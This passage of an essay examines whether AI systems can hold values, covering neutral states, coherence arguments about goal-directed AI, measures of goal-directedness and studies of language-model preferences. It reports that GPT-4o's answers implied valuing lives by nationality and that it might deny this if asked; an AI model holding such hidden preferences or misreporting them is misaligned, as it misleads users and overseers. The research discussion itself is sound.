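On Halldén's assumption, a woman who prefers a holiday to a new coat would rather go without the coat than without the holiday, which sounds reasonable. Brogan could not accept this as a general rule because he thought that all absences are equal in value, and neither good nor bad in themselves. On his view, if embarrassment is worth −300, its absence is worth 0. In the 1960s Nicholas Rescher proposed that the negation of a state has minus the value of that state, which makes the absence of embarrassment worth +300.

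Brogan and Rescher disagree about whether avoiding something bad means gaining something good, but a system that applies either rule to all its goals will make the same choices. Rescher's rule doubles the difference that embarrassment makes, from 300 to 600, and the difference that reproduction makes, from 400 to 800. Dressing properly would then be worth 800 × 0.32 + 600 × 0.74 = 700, twice its earlier value, and the value of everything else that serves these goals would double too. A system that used Rescher's rule for things to avoid and Brogan's for things to pursue would give avoidance twice its proper weight.

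#### Whether there has to be a neutral state

Chisholm and Sosa's definitions work only if some state is indifferent, an assumption Zimmerman accepts as unproblematic. But suppose a pessimist holds that everything is bad, though some things are worse than others. The definitions count a state as bad only if it is worse than an indifferent one. On the pessimist's view no state is indifferent, so by these definitions nothing is bad. His view may be wrong, but it seems odd for a definition to make it contradictory. In *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, Gustafsson (2016) objects more generally that earlier definitions rule out some reasonable theories of value. Erik Carlson claimed to have found definitions that avoid this problem, but Gustafsson's title indicates that he was not persuaded.

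Some philosophers define "better" in terms of "good" and "bad", rather than the reverse. Suppose cake is good and dry bread is neither good nor bad. Under one definition, an option is better than another if it is good and the other is not, so the cake is better. Under another, an option is better if it is not bad and the other is, so the cake is no better, because the bread is not bad. Sven Ove Hansson and Fenrong Liu proposed in 2014 that either condition is enough to make an option better.

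One thing might also be better than another without either being good or bad, as Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) suggests in *Detaching Betterness From Value*. If so, a system could rank all its options and choose the best without dividing them into things to pursue and things to avoid, as in expected-utility theory.

### A goal and its opposite on a blank slate

Under Chisholm and Sosa's original definitions, two states have the same value if neither is better than the other. For a system that ranks nothing, no state is better than another, so every state counts as indifferent, as if the system had compared them all and found them equal. Zimmerman's revised version requires a state to be better or worse than something before it has any value, as Brogan had. The unranked system's states then have no value, not even a neutral one. But the same is true of a RatioBot that gives every state a value of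 5, because none of its states is better than any other.

So neither version tells these two systems apart. Logicians can distinguish them by starting from the relation "at least as good as", which holds between any two states for the constant-utility RatioBot and between no two states for the unranked system.

Nothing is good or bad in either system, and neither can use the names of its goals to decide which to pursue. "Health" sounds like the presence of something and "silence" like an absence, but health can also be described as the absence of illness. Preferring what exists to what does not would itself be a value, and a poor guide, because pain also exists.

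The structure of a ranking also does not show which end is better. Brogan pointed out that he could have started with "worse" instead of "better" without making any objective difference to his system, and that he chose "better" only because people dislike looking on the dark side. A complete, consistent ranking is still complete and consistent when turned upside down. If a blank-slate system found a list with the sister's recovery at one end and her death at the other, it could not tell from the order alone which end to aim for. RatioBot's programmer settles this by telling it to choose the sequence with the highest number. Changing "highest" to "lowest" would make it pursue everything it had avoided, whereas adding 300 to every number would change nothing.

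The closed networks of goals that allowed values of both 5 and −5 have the same ambiguity. A system that searched for value, as Yudkowsky proposed, would have to discover something that favours one direction, as Parfit thought the nature of pain does. A blank-slate system that compares "the sister is in pain" with "the sister is not in pain" has no reason to prefer either, because it can conclude from logic only that exactly one of them is true.

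## How to tell whether a system values anything

RatioBot's programmer can check whether every number on its list is 5. Nobody can inspect an animal or a trained neural network this way, so the search for values usually starts with behaviour. Testing whether a system's behaviour maximizes some utility function is useless, because everything passes.

Any history of behaviour maximizes some utility function, a point that AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Suppose a thermostat checks a room three times, and turns the heater on, leaves it on and then turns it off. With two settings at each check, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A utility function that gives 1 to on-on-off and 0 to the other seven makes the thermostat a perfect maximizer. If the thermostat had been broken and had left the heater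 off throughout, a function that gives 1 only to off-off-off would have fitted just as well. A rock on a hillside is also a perfect maximizer if the function gives 1 only to the history in which it lies still. Finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the system values anything.

Such a function doesn't predict what the thermostat will do at its fourth check. A stricter test would require the function to fit the thermostat's behavior at any temperature. But a function that gives 1 to every history in which the heater is on exactly when the room is below 19°C passes that test too. This function does predict the fourth check, but only because its author copied the thermostat's rule into it.

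A function that gives every history a value of 5 also fits the behaviour of the thermostat and the rock, so their behaviour alone can't show whether they care about one particular history or about nothing.

### The argument from coherence

An older argument starts from the idea that a capable system will avoid needless losses. Suppose a woman has a train ticket to London. She prefers Paris to London, Rome to Paris and London to Rome, and she will pay £10 to swap her ticket for one she prefers. After three swaps she has a ticket to London again and is £30 poorer. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah describes a family of arguments like this one. According to them, if someone departs from expected-utility theory, there is another strategy that never does worse than theirs and is certain to do better in at least one situation. On this view, advanced AI systems that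 avoid such losses will maximize expected utility and so pursue goals.

Shah rejected the last step. According to *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, he reasoned that all behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. Even the woman with the tickets maximizes a function that assigns a utility of 1 to the history in which she makes three swaps and pays £30. We see a loss only because we assume she cares about money and cities and not about swapping tickets.

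Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah. By goal-directed she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A force toward such behaviour could come from repairing cyclic preferences. If the woman notices that she is losing money she cares about, she has a reason to get rid of the cycle, and her choices will then serve her remaining preferences better. But this works only on someone who already values something. A constant-utility chooser has no such reason to change, because it loses nothing it values when it pays £30 for nothing.

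In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley disputed an earlier step. Writers on AI safety often claim that certain theorems show that an agent is liable to choose strategies that another available strategy dominates if it cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. An agent can depart from expected utility without having cyclic preferences by having incomplete ones, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

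Suppose a man can have a sailing holiday, the same holiday plus £50, or a course of piano lessons. He prefers the holiday with the £50 to the holiday without it, but has no preference between the lessons and either holiday. The lessons can't be equal in value to both holidays, because then the holidays would be equal in value to each other and he would not care about the £50. Therefore, no single utility function fits his preferences.

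If he starts with the holiday and the £50, he might swap them for the lessons and then swap the lessons for the holiday alone, which would leave him £50 worse off. He can avoid this loss without filling the gaps in his preferences if he remembers his earlier choices and never accepts anything worse than an option he has already given up. Under this rule, once he has the lessons, he keeps them rather than swapping them for the holiday alone.

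One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The reader took a looser definition from Yudkowsky, under which such a theorem only has to show that anyone who avoids some kind of self-defeating choice has a matching kind of consistency. Some theorems may meet that definition, but the man with the piano lessons still avoids the loss without having a utility function.

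A system that ranks nothing has a preference gap between every pair of options, so it can't end up with something it considers worse than what it gave up. However strong the pressure towards coherence may be on systems that already have preferences, it gives a blank-slate system no reason to acquire any.

### Explaining behaviour as the pursuit of a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more demanding test, on which we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We take the "physical stance" when we use the laws of physics and what we know of its construction.

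*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws explain and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A mechanical description of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

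This test seems to make goals depend on the observer. An engineer with a fast enough computer could predict AlphaGo's moves from the list of numbers without attributing a goal to it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure. But how well a model fits is not a matter of taste, since attributing desires to a stone doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

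#### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's distinction into a calculation. They describe a device by how it turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If the two explanations start with equal chances, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

"Agents and Devices" tests whether a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons is better described as an agent or a device. A device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely for an agent as for a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach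 the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach. A triangle that set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one counted as an agent only if the calculation allowed agents to change their goals.

Whether a system appears to value anything depends on which goals the observer considers. The observer considered only the four balloons as goals, so a triangle that circled because it liked circling would have counted as a device. Considering every imaginable goal would bring back the function that rewards on-on-off. To make goals tailored to one history less likely, the paper suggests giving goals with longer descriptions a lower initial probability.

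#### Predicting better than chance

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of skill. In a single choice among n options, a chooser with skill β takes option d with probability

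π_β(d) = exp(β × EU(d)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′))

where the sum covers all n options. If β is 0, the chooser picks at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best option. For a single choice the measure is

MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(d)] − ln(1/n)

where E is an average over the choices the system actually makes. For a series of choices, the full definition adds up the corresponding terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The skill level that best fits this behaviour is β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Pure chance gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse has a MEG of −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that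 always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and one that moves at random has a MEG of 0.

If every option has the same expected utility, MEG is zero for any behaviour, because the formula gives each of the n options a probability of 1/n whatever β is. The function that gives every history a 5 therefore no longer counts as an explanation. A rock has only one option, so it also gets zero. MacDermott and colleagues exclude functions tailored to one history by measuring goals over the effects of a system's actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leaving out the actions themselves. If actions counted, every system that behaves predictably would get the highest possible score. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative for this reason.

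Adding 300 to every utility also leaves the measure unchanged, but the measure ignores the direction of a preference. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 on the utility function that rewards getting the cheese, because β can be negative. According to the paper, attaching a minus sign to such scores would fix this.

A thermostat can also score 0.69 if the room is cold half the time, the thermostat turns the heater on exactly when the room is cold, and the utility function rewards a comfortable room. If someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat keeps switching as before, but its score falls to zero because it can no longer affect the temperature. The thermostat scores higher on MEG than in Orseau and colleagues' calculation because MEG compares the goal with random choice rather than with a simple mechanical rule.

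When the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is calculated with the one that predicts best, which can produce a false goal. For example, a constant-utility RatioBot that breaks ties by going left has a MEG of zero on its real list, but an observer who hasn't seen the list will find that a preference for the left predicts every move. Similarly, in an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a program could get its reward in any of several squares but always went to the nearest ones, so it appeared strongly directed at those squares alone.

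Changing how a system's actions affect the world can sometimes show that it lacks a goal it appeared to have. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if it learned that its decisions affected the world differently. If an engineer secretly replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, whereas a person would stop as soon as she noticed. The tie-breaking robot would also fail this test, since it would keep giving the "left" command even if that command now moved it right.

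### Looking for goals inside a system

A system's internal workings can provide evidence missing from its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs. If the current state stands for a belief, the next state must stand for that belief correctly updated on what the system has just observed. To count as an agent, the system must also act optimally for some goal, given those beliefs. Scientist AI's designers hope to build a system that only updates its beliefs, which would make it a reasoner but not an agent.

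A description that fits a system's internal states is weaker evidence that the system values something than a goal shown to cause its choices. In RatioBot, a programmer can change one number on the list and watch the robot take a different route. Researchers would like to do the same with a neural network by finding its representation of a goal, changing it and checking whether the network's choices change to match.

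Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out a partial test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid, which it saw as text, to a goal square. They then trained small programs called probes to work out what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and its best guess for the goal was on average less than two squares off. About 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the probe's map. Many of these mistakes therefore look like attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map.

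To test what caused the model's moves, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The experiment shows that the model contains information about the goal, but the researchers leave open whether what the probes found causes its moves.

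The goal square also came from the prompt, so the model's pursuit of it is weak evidence of what the model valued beforehand. Its behaviour towards a key in the grid is better evidence. The model always collected the key when it needed it to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Nothing in the task gave the key any value, so the model's tendency to seek it must have existed before the task began. That tendency could be a habit rather than a value. A further experiment could put the key on a longer path and measure how many extra steps the model would take to get it.

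### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the largest claim about values in existing systems. They asked language models which of two possible states of the world they would prefer, and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, usually asking each question ten times, and presented the options in both orders.

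They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a horse has a mean of 1 and a kayak a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse with a probability of Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

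Larger models fitted this pattern better. Given three outcomes chosen at random, someone who tossed a coin to choose between each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted the models' answers to comparisons that were not used for the fitting, and did so increasingly well as models grew. A function written to match one history could not predict new answers in this way.

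The researchers found signs that the utilities were more than a summary of "A" and "B" answers. Simple probes could predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The comparisons also revealed preferences that developers probably did not choose. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

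The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' training text is the cause. This is compatible with the simulator view. A model could answer consistently because it portrays one character consistently, and the probes would then be measuring that character's preferences. The museum answers don't rule this out, because the same character could be giving them. Stronger evidence would be preferences that also affected what a model did when it was using tools and nobody had asked about them.

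#### When the answer depends on the wording

In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions or renamed the options. The order of the options sometimes mattered. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. The researchers concluded that models express indifference by always answering "A". Counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate.

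This treatment is reasonable for most purposes, but it hides the difference between a tie and a gap. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,500 and the car. It would presumably still prefer $3,500 to $3,000, so its preferences would have a gap, like those of the man with the piano lessons. The amounts in the published example are too far apart to tell whether GPT-4o has such a gap. If a model answered "A" to every question, the averaging would give all 500 outcomes the same utility, even though the model had never ranked any of them.

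Other studies have found less stability. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options. For one subset, 92 to 98 per cent of answers stayed the same when the options were reordered and the question mentioned no time horizon. When the question did mention one, the order mattered much more, and for Anthropic's Claude models it mattered most at 20 to 50 years. Adding context, such as an emphasis on long-term thinking, could push one family of models towards the long-term option and another away from it. If a few words can reverse a choice, a utility function fitted to such choices describes the model together with the prompt.

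*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies a different task, in which a model judges what a person with certain described preferences would want. It tests whether one stable utility function in dollars can reproduce the average judgements, and finds that it cannot. Because the preferences belong to someone else, this is not direct evidence about the model's own values. But it suggests that some inconsistency comes from how models make numerical judgements, regardless of what, if anything, they value.

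#### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) challenged *Utility Engineering* more directly. The researchers repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill, to test whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the models' inconsistent choices. If the noise is the same for every item, the choices must follow a rule: for example, if A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 70 per cent of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, and significant violations remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed.

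A system can break the rule and still fit Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model, because the model lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. A then beats B 99 per cent of the time but beats C only 74 per cent of the time, even though C ranks below B. Majority cycles are harder to reconcile with their model, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time in the model. GPT-OSS-20B produced such a cycle when it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

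Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one or another each time it answers. Mixing consistent rankings can produce cycles, as it does in voting. If three voters rank three candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The researchers estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas behaved like a mixture of about 4.9 rankings, and Gemma 4 31B's like a single ranking. For jokes, the estimate for Gemma 4 31B was about 3.1. The larger figures are uncertain because the method became less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data. The researchers present the mixture as a description of how models behave and don't claim to have found separate rankings inside them.

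The results on factual questions are a reason to be cautious about calling these rankings values. It took about 4.9 rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities had more people. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, so the mixture probably reflects confused knowledge. Confusion could also produce some of the cycles in the answers to moral questions. Model size may explain part of the disagreement with *Utility Engineering*, which found that cycles became rarer as models grew. Its largest open model had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest of Chawla and colleagues' seven models had 35 billion.

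#### What trained models reveal about a priori value

A language model such as GPT-4o may have preferences before a conversation starts, and in that sense they can be a priori. But training on human text, and on human judgements of its answers, has already shaped any preferences it has. Its answers therefore do not show what a reasoner without that training would have come to value.

Researchers could also run these tests at intervals during training. An untrained network's answers would presumably average out to 50–50 on every pair, and a ranking would appear later. That result would show that training can give a system preferences, but it wouldn't show that reasoning can.

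A closer test would keep the network's parameters fixed. Researchers would first confirm the system ranked nothing, making one option slightly better to check for gaps as well as ties. They would then let it reason for a long time without rewarding any conclusion, and compare its choices before and after. If a preference appeared, they would change how its actions affected the world to rule out a tie-breaking habit. A language model would be a poor subject even for this test, because it learned to reason from people who already valued things, and its reasoning might reproduce their values.
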